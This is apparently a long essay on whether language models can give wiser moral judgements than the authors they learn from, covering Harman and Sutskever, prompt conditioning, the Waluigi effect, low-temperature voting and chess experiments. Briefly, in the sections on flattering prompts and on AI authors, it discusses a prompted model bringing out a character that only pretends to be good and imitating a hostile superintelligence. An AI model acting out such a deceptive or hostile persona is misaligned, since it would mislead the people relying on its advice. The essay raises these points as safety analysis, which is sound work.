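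The same trick might work on some practical questions. A model asked whether it is wise to lend money to a brother may repeat a proverb. But if the prompt is a diary that records the loan in March and breaks off the following spring, the model has to predict how such loans tend to turn out. Similarly, a diary that mentions a broken mirror in January will probably go on to describe an ordinary February, not bad luck. The predictions could still be misleading, because people are more likely to write about a loan that ended in a quarrel than one that the brother quietly repaid. But they might be better than the proverb, and knowing how things turn out is a large part of practical wisdom.

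But the diary records only what happened and perhaps what the diarist thought about it, not whether making the loan was right. Someone could seek a better verdict from the model by prompting it for a wiser speaker, or by using reward training to draw out judgement that its usual authors would not have shown. The remaining question is whether predicting human writing would give the model any better moral judgement to draw out.

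### Whether moral truths affect what people write

Brahe's entries depended on where Mars was. Knowing moral truths would similarly help a model predict text only if those truths affected what people write. Philosophers argued about a very similar question long before language models existed.

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why she thinks so, we need to mention the proton, because it made the trail. Someone else turns a corner, sees some youths set fire to a cat, and immediately judges that this is wrong. Harman argued that we can explain this judgement by mentioning only what the youths did and the observer's upbringing and psychology. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference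 to the explanation.

Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed with Harman in his essay "Moral Explanations" (1985). He pointed out that people often explain events by moral facts, and that many of these explanations seem good. For example, Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, and what he did explains why people believe he was depraved. Sturgeon argued that if Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have done those things, and people would not have believed he was depraved. Similarly, if the youths had been doing nothing wrong, they would have been doing something different, and the observer would not have condemned it. Harman's argument seems to require a case in which the youths still burn the cat but do nothing wrong, and Sturgeon saw no good reason to think such a case was possible.

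A defender of Harman can accept all of this and still say that the act's cruelty explains the observer's judgement without appeal to its wrongness. A defender of Sturgeon can reply that the act is wrong because it is cruel, so the two explanations don't compete. The dispute remains unsettled, and depends partly on whether moral facts are just facts about things like cruelty and suffering, described in other words.

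Neither philosopher was writing about language models, so applying their views to models is an inference. If Harman is right, a model could in principle predict everything people write about right and wrong from their psychology and circumstances, and training would never reward it for tracking moral truth as such. If Sturgeon is right, injustice can help explain a society's revolts and reforms as well as its opinions, and a model that tracked injustice might predict those events better.

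Even then, a model might predict each revolt from prices, taxes and local grievances without learning what made those societies unjust, just as the Keplerian model in the orbit experiments predicted orbits without a good grasp of the forces. Cunningham's trick would also be harder to use, because a chronicle doesn't record injustice as directly as an astronomer's report gives the position of Venus. It may record that the peasants burned down the manor, but the reader still has to judge whether the lord had treated them unjustly.

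Harman's view would not make models worse off than people, however, because if moral truths influence no one's judgements, they don't influence the wisest author's either. That author's wisdom must come from somewhere else, perhaps from reasoning carefully about what they already know and care about, and training on text can reward a model for learning to reason. The list on the web page rewards a model for factoring because the writer multiplied correctly, even though prime numbers did not act on the writer as Mars acted on Brahe's eyes. If every moral argument in the corpus were sound, predicting them would similarly reward sound moral reasoning. But many are rationalizations, which weaken that reward, just as a list of products would teach much less arithmetic if half its rows were wrong and nothing showed which half.

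Ideal verdicts could also be connected to human writing without moral truths causing anything. Firth's ideal observer and Yudkowsky's volition both tie the ideal verdict to how people would respond under better conditions. If either view is right, ideal verdicts depend on human dispositions, which certainly influence what people write.

Suppose Fred, who wanted the diamond and asked for the wrong box, keeps a diary. In the morning he writes that he has chosen box A. In the evening, after opening it, he writes that he wishes he had chosen box B. To predict the evening entry, a model has to learn what Fred wanted as well as what he asked for. The corpus contains many second thoughts like this, in apologies, retractions, memoirs and letters written after a quarrel. A model that predicts them well has learned something about how people's judgements change when they find out more or calm down.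 The model would need this kind of knowledge to estimate an idealized reflector's verdict, and it could have more of it than any one author, since no author has read so many people's second thoughts.

This seems to be the best case for thinking that prediction could teach a model something about wisdom that the writers it learns from lack, but it has two weaknesses. First, people also change their minds because they are tired or afraid of what the neighbours will think, and training rewards a model as much for predicting these changes as for predicting those that come from growing wiser. Second, to separate the two kinds, somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements, and that is already a moral judgement.

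The other weakness is that people's real second thoughts come after only limited time and study. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model which has only fitted curves will fail on cases unlike those it has seen, while one that has found the mechanism can handle them. A model could learn how regret usually develops well enough to predict how most people will feel about a decision ten years later. It might still have no sound basis for predicting what they would conclude after five hundred years of careful study, because there are no records of anyone doing that.

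## Asking the model to write as someone wiser than any author

A prompt can describe a person wiser than anyone whose writing is in the corpus. In 2023, Sutskever told Patel that if the network is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, he said, but there was "a pretty good chance" that the network could extrapolate how they would behave.

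Patel asked where the network would get that insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. To predict them well, a model has to work out the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind their actions. It should then be able to predict what someone with a new mix of characteristics would do, even someone with far greater mental ability than other people. He added that this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He was therefore claiming that a model can go some way beyond its authors, which is a weaker claim than saying it can stand in for an idealized reflector.

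### How a prompt changes the likely author

Researchers call it conditioning when they steer a model by giving it text that its continuation must fit. A base model has no separate channel for instructions, so a description of a wise speaker is simply more text, and the model has to predict what would follow it. A perfect predictor would do this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a certain kind of author wrote the prompt:

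P(author | prompt) = P(author) × P(prompt | author) / P(prompt)

The first term on the right is how common that kind of author is, and the second is how often such an author would write those words. The predictor then continues the text as each kind of author would, in proportion to these new probabilities, though real models only approximate this.

Suppose a corpus contains three kinds of passage, and the prompt is "Here is the advice of the wisest person who ever lived." With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

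| Kind of passage | Share of the corpus | How often it opens with the prompt | Probability given the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful essays | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Self-help | 30% | 10 in 100,000 | 49% |
| Fiction | 60% | 5 in 100,000 | 49% |

Asking the model to write as someone wiser than any author makes a careful essay less likely, because careful essayists seldom introduce anyone that way. A better prompt would be the first paragraph of a careful argument. If careful essayists were 50 times as likely as other writers to write that paragraph, the probability of a careful essay would rise from 10% to about 85%.

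A good prompt can therefore get much better answers from a model than the model gives by default. But Bayes' rule only changes how much weight each author gets, and the last step of Zhang and colleagues' proof holds for unequal weights too. If the model could only choose among the authors it had read, the ideal prompt would give all the weight to the best of them, and the answers would be only as good as that author's.

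However, a trained network can respond to a description that fits nobody in the corpus, because it does not store a list of authors. What it writes then depends on how it generalizes. Sutskever's reply relies on this, and requires the model both to take the description at face value and to be able to work out what such a person would write.

### Praise that the model has reason to doubt

*Conditioning Predictive Models* includes a demonstration with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The researchers gave the model a title announcing a full solution to the AI alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model continued by explaining that there is no single solution. When the researchers added to the title that this was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote more confidently that the report "presents a full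 solution" and described what its sections would cover. But as the paper points out, a prompt can only make it seem that a certain text exists, and that text may claim to solve a problem without actually solving it.

*The Waluigi Effect* (Nardo, 2023) considers prompts that flatter a character to get better answers from the model. The model will give the right answer if it treats the flattery as true, but the flattery is weak evidence, because extravagant praise is much more common in fiction than in accurate descriptions of people. Adding that the story is completely factual does not help much, since a novelist could write that too. Because a novelist has to write the character's lines, even a character described as the wisest woman in the world will be no wiser than the novelist can make her.

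The essay is named after a Nintendo character, the mischievous counterpart of the well-behaved Luigi. Nardo argued that a prompt describing a good character also makes it easier to bring out the opposite character, who may be pretending to be good. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be a sage, who always talks sense, or a charlatan, who talks sense half the time. Each sensible remark doubles the odds that the speaker is the sage. After ten of them, the probability that the speaker is a charlatan is 1 in 1,025. But a single foolish remark would show that the speaker is the charlatan, because the sage never makes one.

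Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation would always expose the bad character. A commenter used an example like this one to show that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the chance of ever hearing a foolish remark is 50% at the start and falls with every sensible one. Another commenter replied that a model that can consider only the last ten remarks always assigns the charlatan a probability of at least 1 in 1,025, so the charlatan will eventually appear. Nardo then conceded that the collapse isn't inevitable but maintained that a limited memory favours the bad character. A third commenter expected most of the problem to disappear once models had read many conversations in which a helpful assistant stays helpful.

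Even a perfect memory would not help someone who wants the model to write as a speaker wiser than any author. The prompt can include sensible remarks as evidence of the speaker's wisdom, but a person has to supply them, so the wisest real author might have written them too. The remarks can rule out fools and clumsy charlatans. To distinguish the wisest author from someone wiser, the prompt has to rely on its description of the speaker, which is easy to fake.

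Asking for text from a wiser future has a similar problem. GPT-3.5 tended to write as someone of the present even when the prompt told it otherwise. A related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The researchers weakly believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. If a model does this, asking it for a moral treatise from 2200 will produce a present-day writer's idea of one. The researchers suggest labelling every training document with its true date and source, so that a label in the prompt counts as better evidence than a claim in the text. This should reduce the amount of fiction, but no training document would be labelled as the work of someone wiser than all the corpus's authors.

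### When the likeliest author is an AI

The harder a request is for any human to satisfy, the more likely it is that the author of a text that satisfies it is not human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, exceptional human players were the best explanation for such a game, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of an AI.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to a human writing a certain brilliant treatise this year, and one in ten thousand to an advanced AI writing it. Given that the treatise exists, the probability that an AI wrote it is about 99%. This holds even if the training data contains nothing by such an AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to such an AI existing.

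*Conditioning Predictive Models* is mainly about safety. The AI that the model imitates might be hostile to people, and the imitation could be dangerous even if the model were far less capable than that AI. The paper compares this to taking advice from a human researcher who is trying hard to say what a malicious superintelligence would say.

A model imitating a superhuman AI might not be wise either. Its idea of such an AI comes from novels, speculation about the future and the writing of real AI systems, which themselves learned largely from people. Its reply could be as fictional as the invented sage's. The reply could also be wiser than any human author's, but imitating an AI gives no reason to expect that.

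Some proposed remedies set the text in the past or in a world where a disaster has held back computing. For example, a prompt could present the text as a letter from 1850. This would make an AI author very unlikely, but a letter-writer in 1850 also wouldn't know anything people have learned since.

The paper also suggests asking for less, arguing that conditioning alone cannot safely produce anything beyond what a conceivable human society could do. This still leaves room for a person somewhat wiser than any who has lived, which is close to Sutskever's more cautious claim. To find out how much to ask for, the paper proposes asking for more in each successive prompt and stopping when the answers no longer improve. That would work for programming, but there is no agreed test of wisdom, so nobody would know when to stop.

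### A chess model with adjustable skill

Even if the model treats the description as true, it still has to predict what the person would write. This would be easier if it represented qualities such as skill on a scale that could be turned up. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found a representation like this in a small language model trained on 16 million online chess games. The training text contained only the moves, which the model processed one character at a time, without the players' ratings. But strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating a player's strength helps to predict the next one. A simple linear readout of the model's internal state could tell players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050 about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for an untrained network of the same design.

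Karvonen then averaged the model's internal state over 2,000 games by stronger players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weaker ones. The result is a list of numbers, called a skill vector, that can be added to the model's internal state while it plays. Adding the vector raised the model's score against the chess program Stockfish, at its weakest setting, from 69.6% to 72.3%, counting a draw as half a win. Subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%.

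The vector helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The readout classified 99.4% of such games as the work of weak players, so the model had probably been continuing them as a weak player would, even though it could play better. A prompt that sounds foolish may worsen a language model's judgement in the same way, and changing the prompt or the internal state may restore it.

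Even with the vector, the model was weaker than the average player in its data. If Stockfish's weakest setting has a rating of about 1,300, as Karvonen estimates, the model's rating under the usual formula is about 1,440 without the vector and 1,470 with it. The average rating in the training games was 1,690. Karvonen suggests that the gain in ordinary games may have been small because the model was already weaker than the people it was imitating, which left little ability for the vector to bring out.

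### Asking for a record score

Research on training networks to act provides a closer test of Sutskever's idea. The network is trained on records of past attempts at a task, each with its total score, called the return. It learns to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the return they went on to get. To use the network, one enters a high return and takes the actions it predicts. Researchers call the result a return-conditioned policy. Entering a high return is much like writing a prompt that says the speaker is very wise, except that the quality is given as a number.

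Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the network applies Bayes' rule. In situation s, when asked for return g, it takes action a with probability

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

It therefore starts from what people did and gives more weight to the actions that more often led to the requested return. The paper also proves a limit on how far the policy can fall short of that return. Suppose a task has H steps, each action has an unexpected result with probability at most ε, and the people in the data reach the requested return with probability at least α from every starting point. Then the average shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)H². If actions always have the expected result, ε is zero and the policy achieves exactly the requested return, as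 long as α is above zero. If nobody in the data ever reached that return, α is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

When results involve luck, asking for the highest return can be a mistake even if someone has achieved it. Suppose one option always gives a return of 0.9, and another gives 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Only people who took the gamble ever got 1, so a policy asked for 1 will always gamble and average 0.1. A prompt that asks for the advice of the most successful person in history may have the same flaw, since some of the most successful people took foolish risks and got lucky.

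In another experiment, the data came from a point wandering at random around a plane. The point scored +1 for each moment in a target area and -1 for each moment in a ring around it. Hardly any attempts ended with a positive total, and return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. They did well when the point earned partial credit for being near the target, because even the poor attempts could then be ranked by their returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the quality of the best attempts in the data fundamentally limits the method.

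*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that as researchers requested higher returns from a policy, its actual return rose until it was close to the best in the data. When they requested more than that, it dropped sharply. The size of the drop depended on the data and the design of the network, and the paper set out to make such policies more reliable, so a collapse is not inevitable.

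These were small networks trained on narrow tasks, and a large language model has far more to generalize from. Still, they did what Sutskever proposed with a measurable quality, and asking for something better than the best example made the results worse. If language models behave similarly, a prompt that describes an impossibly wise person could produce worse advice than one that describes a very sensible real person. The drop might also go unnoticed, because advice about how to live doesn't come with scores like the ones that made it obvious here.

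### How later training can narrow the choice of speakers

An assistant's further training favours some kinds of answer over others. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this also makes a model worse at speaking for other points of view. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, and they did this with three different models.

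At first, the models could answer from either side when told to. As training continued, they increasingly chose the answer they had learned to favour, even when told to follow the opposing value. The same thing happened on work and family questions, which the researchers had left out of training. It also happened, though later, when the models answered in their own words.

To check whether the models understood the opposing value but declined to follow it, the researchers described a value and asked which of the two answers expressed it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also could no longer reliably identify the right answer. Further training on this recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

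Dierking and colleagues made their training deliberately one-sided to isolate the effect, and they say it is not meant to represent how companies train assistants. But the result matters for anyone who asks an assistant to speak as an idealized reflector, because such a reflector might reject some of the values the developers trained into the model. A model that could no longer recognize the alternatives would attribute the developers' values to the reflector, and the developers could easily mistake this for independent confirmation of those values.

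### Whether wisdom can be extrapolated

To extrapolate to writing wiser than any of its examples, a model has to represent wisdom as a matter of degree and have examples at many degrees. Whatever separates wise writing from foolish writing must also separate the wisest example from writing that is wiser still.

Models probably represent something like wisdom, because knowing that a writer is sensible helps to predict what they will write next. Finding that representation is harder than finding the one for chess skill. Karvonen could sort games by the players' ratings, which depend on who won. To build a wisdom vector, somebody would have to decide which texts are wise, and the vector would also pick up anything else those texts had in common, such as a calm tone or long sentences. Strengthening it might make the model sound more solemn without making it wiser.

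The corpus has plenty of examples of folly and ordinary good sense but fewer of great wisdom, and people disagree about which ones those are. The wandering point shows that a range of poor and middling examples can be useful if something marks which are better, but nothing in a corpus does this as reliably as a score.

The hardest condition to meet is that the difference between less wise and wiser writing must still lead to greater wisdom when extended past the wisest author. The equivalent condition holds in chess, where programs play far better than any person. Wisdom may be different, because much of it seems to depend on balance. Aristotle held that courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Sensible people often take longer to decide than foolish people, because they wait until they have the facts. A model that extended this difference far enough would describe someone who never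 decides anything.

Many societies have come to care about the interests of more and more people, and a model could extend that trend to animals, embryos or plants. But thoughtful people disagree about which of these extensions would be progress, so the trend alone doesn't show how far to follow it.

Sutskever's idea looks more promising if the prompt describes the conditions under which a person is judging rather than how wise they are. People's second thoughts show how more information or a night's sleep changes their judgements, and other writing shows the effect of having no stake in the matter. A model might learn the effect of each condition separately and then combine them to predict what someone would say about a family quarrel if they knew all the facts, had thought about it for a month and stood to gain nothing. Perhaps no author has ever met all these conditions, although many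 have met one or two. This fits Sutskever's remark about combining characteristics, and no single condition has to go beyond what the model has seen.

This approach might still fail. The conditions could interact, for example if people with no stake in a quarrel also tend not to understand it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that return-conditioned policies generally cannot join the good part of one attempt to the good part of another, even with unlimited data. Still, this approach gives a more specific reason to expect an improvement on the best author than a general appeal to wisdom does. The improvement would probably be modest, because the corpus covers only the amounts of time and information that people have had, and a larger one would require the model to do more of the thinking itself.

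## Averaging out individual errors

At temperature 1, a model that perfectly imitates its authors scores no better than the average author. But different authors make different mistakes. If their most common answer is the right one, the model can score higher than any of them by always giving that answer. Lowering the temperature to near 0 makes it do this without further training.

### Why a low temperature acts as a vote

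To apply a temperature T, software raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the earlier example of three authors, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling. The model is then right about 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the best author. At a temperature of 0.1, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

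The learned probabilities are an average over the authors, so the most probable answer is the one that would win a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is a temperature below which the model beats the best author if and only if always giving this winning answer earns a higher average reward than the best author gets. This is because the model's expected reward approaches the reward for always giving the winning answer as the temperature falls towards 0.

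Their simplest case has only one author. Suppose she knows the answer to every question on a test with four options per question, but nine times out of ten she ignores it and picks an option at random. She is right 32.5% of the time and chooses each wrong option 22.5% of the time. The right option is still her most frequent choice, so a model trained only on her answers makes almost no mistakes near temperature 0. Cunningham lists noise like hers first among his five reasons an imitator might beat people, because on many tasks answers vary a great deal, both between people and for the same person.

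The most common answer among several authors can be right even when each author is usually wrong. Suppose one author is right 40% of the time and otherwise makes mistake A, while another is right 40% of the time and otherwise makes mistake B. Together they give the right answer 40% of the time and each mistake 30% of the time, so the right answer is the most common. Even a single expert can make the right answer the most common among any number of people who are guessing, provided that the guesses are spread evenly over the options.

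In ordinary prose, lowering the temperature does not always select the majority's answer, because temperature acts on one token at a time and not on whole answers. If 40% of writers answer a question with "Yes", 30% with "No" and 30% with "Never", the most probable first word is "Yes", although 60% of the writers disagree.

### What averaging does to estimates

When the answers are numbers, a model or its user can average them instead of taking a vote. Let s₁ to sₙ be the estimates, c their average and θ the truth. Then

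(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the estimates. We can derive this by writing each sᵢ − θ as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it and averaging over the estimates. The cross term disappears because differences from an average add up to zero. When Ann, Ben and Cara estimated the heights of two buildings, their average squared error was 10.5 and the spread of their estimates was 8, which leaves 2.5 for the averaged answer.

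Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It implies that whenever people disagree, the average of their answers is closer to the truth than a typical individual answer. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that averaging also beats picking an answer at random under any other strictly convex measure of error. Strictly convex roughly means that each extra metre of error counts for more than the one before.

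Yudkowsky, in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to reading much into the identity. It is pure algebra, and would hold even if the "estimates" were the silicon content of pebbles. It also depends on squaring the errors. He imagines a professor who tells his students that they have all missed the answer in the same direction and that he will deduct the square root of each error from their grades. If three students are too high by 1, 3 and 5, a randomly chosen answer loses 1.66 marks on average, while the averaged answer loses 1.73. With some practical mistakes, too, a larger error does little extra harm, as when missing the last train by an hour is about as bad as missing it by a minute.

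The identity also compares the average with a typical person, but the limit argument is about the best person. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that a simple average is not always wise when the individual it is compared with isn't chosen at random, for example when skilled people are more likely to be picked. They also proved that some rule for combining the answers, fixed in advance, always makes the crowd wise.

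Another formula in Page's slides shows which errors averaging leaves behind. The expected squared error of an average of n estimates is

B² + Var/n + [(n − 1)/n] Cov

where B is the average bias, Var is the average variance of the individual estimates and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of them, which measures how far they go wrong together. Suppose B is 2, Var is 9 and Cov is 3. One person's expected squared error is then 13. For a hundred people it is about 7.06, and for a million it is 7. Adding more people removes the errors that are peculiar to each of them. It does nothing about a bias they share or about their tendency to err on the same occasions.

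### Condorcet's jury theorem

The corresponding result for votes dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that decides between two answers by majority. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. His theorem is that a larger group is then more likely to be right, with the probability approaching 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

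Independence is the weak assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voting in secret is not enough to make jurors independent, because people who never influence each other can still go wrong for the same reason. For example, they may have heard the same lying witness, or they may share a language, a method or a set of concepts. The people whose writing makes up a corpus are even less independent than jurors who vote in secret, since they also read, quote and copy one another. If a hundred of them repeat what one authority said, their statements reflect only one judgement.

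One way to rescue the theorem is to consider each set of shared circumstances separately, since the voters' remaining errors within a set may well be independent. But in some circumstances, such as a trial with a convincing liar, most voters will probably be wrong, and a larger group is then more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. The conclusion of a more realistic theorem is therefore that, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the group cannot beat the facts." As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side.

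All of these theorems assume that one answer is correct whatever the group decides, which is controversial for moral questions. But that answer can be the idealized reflector's verdict, as in the proof about perfect copies, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on how the vote turns out. The theorems therefore don't require moral truths to exist independently of people.

### Chess models that outplayed their sources

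Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings make it possible to check whether a model plays better than the people it learned from. They took about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

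At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1,450 for the model trained on players rated up to 1,000. Even the lower rating implies, by the usual formula, that this model would score about 93% against the strongest players it learned from.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took the model trained on the weakest players and compared its moves near temperature 0 with its possible moves at temperature 1 in the same positions. On average, the lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably well until one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the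 sensible move is still the most common one, so the model chooses it at low temperature.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough. They argue that a player rated 1,000 is something like a 1,500-rated player who makes many random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2,000-rated one. The stronger player may know something the weaker one doesn't, in which case no number of weaker players would supply it.

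They checked this by measuring how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than a hundred times. Moves varied most in the games with the lowest cut-off and least in those with the highest, as their explanation predicts. But this trend comes from three data sets, and mostly from openings and endgames, because almost every position in the middle of a game is unique. The two successful models also levelled off at about the same strength, although their training games had different cut-offs, so the limit might be what a small network can learn about chess without seeing a board. Karvonen's chess model, which learned from stronger players, also played below their average strength.

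Unique positions also matter because, after about move 15, the model hardly ever has several recorded moves from the same position to average. It has to treat different positions as similar, so it averages something closer to a habit of play than a list of answers. The same is true of advice. Perhaps nobody has written about one particular family's quarrel over a house, but thousands of people have written about similar quarrels. A model can average over those only if it groups together the cases that really are alike.

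The researchers also tested several language models on questions about short Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the scores, which supports the claim that a low temperature removes errors. But the experiment did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from, so it is not evidence that a language model can surpass those people.

### A hundred sources that are usually wrong

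Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote where they could control every source's mistakes. They took a network of facts with the structure of a real database and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could already know the answers. For each fact, a simulated expert had a fixed chance of believing the truth. Otherwise, it believed a false version with one name swapped for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on short paragraphs stating what each expert believed.

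With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of them correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

This is possible because, on a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 are scattered over many falsehoods, none of which gets as many as 20 votes. If 25 of those 80 had believed the same falsehood, the model would have learned it instead. In the experiment, blocs like that could arise only by chance, because each expert's errors were drawn independently. Abreu and colleagues say that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, so a majority vote will not always help. TruthfulQA found this in practice, when GPT-3 repeated popular superstitions at temperature 0.

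Even when the vote works, the winning answer is always one that some author was already inclined to give, so the vote makes a model more reliable but gives it no new answers. Zhang and colleagues claim only to have removed errors, and they caution against taking their chess result as a sign of approaching superintelligence: "we do not present evidence that low temperature sampling leads to novel abstract reasoning".

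This refutes premise 2 of the limit argument as a claim about the whole record, and the chess models are a measured counterexample. It does not refute the stricter claim that the model never improves on the best answer any author would give to a particular question.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the same three authors answer ten yes-or-no questions. As before, they are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on nine of them. The tenth touches on a prejudice that all three grew up with, and each is right with probability only 0.2.

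| | First nine questions | Tenth question | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Second author | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Best author | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Perfect copy, temperature 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| A single vote by the three authors | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Most probable answer, temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The model at temperature 0 easily beats the best author, although a single vote by the three authors does not. The model has learned how often each author would give each answer, which is like letting all three vote many times. This helps only if the authors' answers to the same question would vary from one occasion to the next. If each author would always give the same answer to a given question, there are only three votes to count, and the model does no better than the single vote.

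On the tenth question, the model is always wrong. Someone reading the authors' own writing would find the right answer a fifth of the time and might stop to think about it, but someone asking the model never sees it. The model still gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, so sampling repeatedly at temperature 1 would recover it.

But the reader could not tell that this minority deserved attention. The minority view has a probability of 0.3 on the first nine questions, where it is always wrong, and 0.2 on the tenth, where it is right. The authors agree more on the tenth question, where most of them are wrong, so a reader who judged reliability by agreement would trust the model most on the question it gets wrong.

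### Benjamin Lay and the errors of an age

The acceptance of slavery is the standard example of a moral error that an age shared. Some people recognised the error early, including Benjamin Lay, who left a long record. Lay was an English Quaker, born in Colchester in 1681, who settled in the American colonies. His opposition to slavery grew out of experiences that few of his later neighbours had shared. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he spent years at sea among sailors of many nations, heard their stories of the slave trade, and then kept a shop in Barbados for 18 months. Bryn Mawr College's *Benjamin Lay* dates his passionate interest in slavery to his stay in Barbados.

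In 1737 Benjamin Lay attacked slaveholders, and Quaker ministers in particular, in a book that Quaker Theology's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* puts at 57,000 words. The Quaker Overseers refused to publish it, as Quaker Universalist Voice recounts, so Benjamin Franklin printed it. At the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting in 1738, Lay ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a pouch of red berry juice, splashing the people sitting near him. The Yearly Meeting disowned him that year on the stated grounds that he had never truly been a Friend and had obtained his travelling papers irregularly.

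If a language model trained on everything written in English up to 1738 were asked at temperature 0 whether a Christian may own slaves, it would probably give the most common answer among people who had written about the question. Lay's book would be a tiny part of the corpus. In its full title, which begins *All Slave-Keepers that Keep the Innocent in Bondage*, Lay mentions Quakers who had written against slavery for years, but he also complains that ministers and magistrates in America lived by the practice, and people like them wrote a good deal of what survives. Most of the training data about Lay himself would be minutes of meetings. According to Quaker Theology, these show that he was reviled for disrupting worship even before his main campaign against slavery, so the model would have good statistical reason to treat him as a crank.

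The vote was also unfair in a way the jury theorems do not cover, because enslaved people knew more about slavery than anyone, but hardly any of them could get their views into print. The refusal to publish Lay's book is a small example of how views were kept out of print. A corpus records the opinions of people who could write and find a printer, and many of them had the same reasons to be wrong.

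For every lone dissenter like Lay, the corpus of 1738 must have included many writers who were alone in their opinions because those opinions were foolish. A majority vote discards both kinds of opinion, which improves the answer on most questions.

### Which moral errors are independent

A moral error tends to average out if its cause varies from one author to the next. One writer is too harsh about an unfaithful husband because of her own divorce, and another is too lenient because he has been unfaithful himself. Someone writes a bitter letter late at night that would have been kinder after breakfast. Others misremember a fact or get carried away by a clever phrase. These causes push authors in different directions, so the most common advice about whether to forgive a brother is probably better than most individual advice.

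Biases that aren't random can still cancel if they are opposed. Landlords and tenants both judge rent disputes in their own favour, so their views may average out to a reasonable one if the corpus has plenty of writing by both, but not if only landlords write.

Averaging does not remove errors that nearly all writers make for the same reason. Most authors may belong to a class that profits from a practice, or everyone may have learned the same doctrine as a child. Writers may also be wrong because nobody has yet discovered a relevant fact, such as whether some animal feels pain. A missing concept can also cause shared errors, because people find it hard to object to a wrong that they have no word for.

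Many errors of this sort belong to one time or place, and a corpus that covers several centuries can average them out. A current model condemns slavery at any temperature, presumably because nearly everyone who has written about it since abolition does too. Their writing outweighs that of Lay's contemporaries, whose error is averaged out like other local mistakes. But far more text survives from recent decades than from any earlier period, so the errors of the present are the least likely to be averaged out.

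Some errors may be common to people in every age. Writers everywhere seem to favour their own group over strangers and the living over those not yet born. If an idealized reflector would reject some of this partiality, averaging all human writing would not reveal the error.

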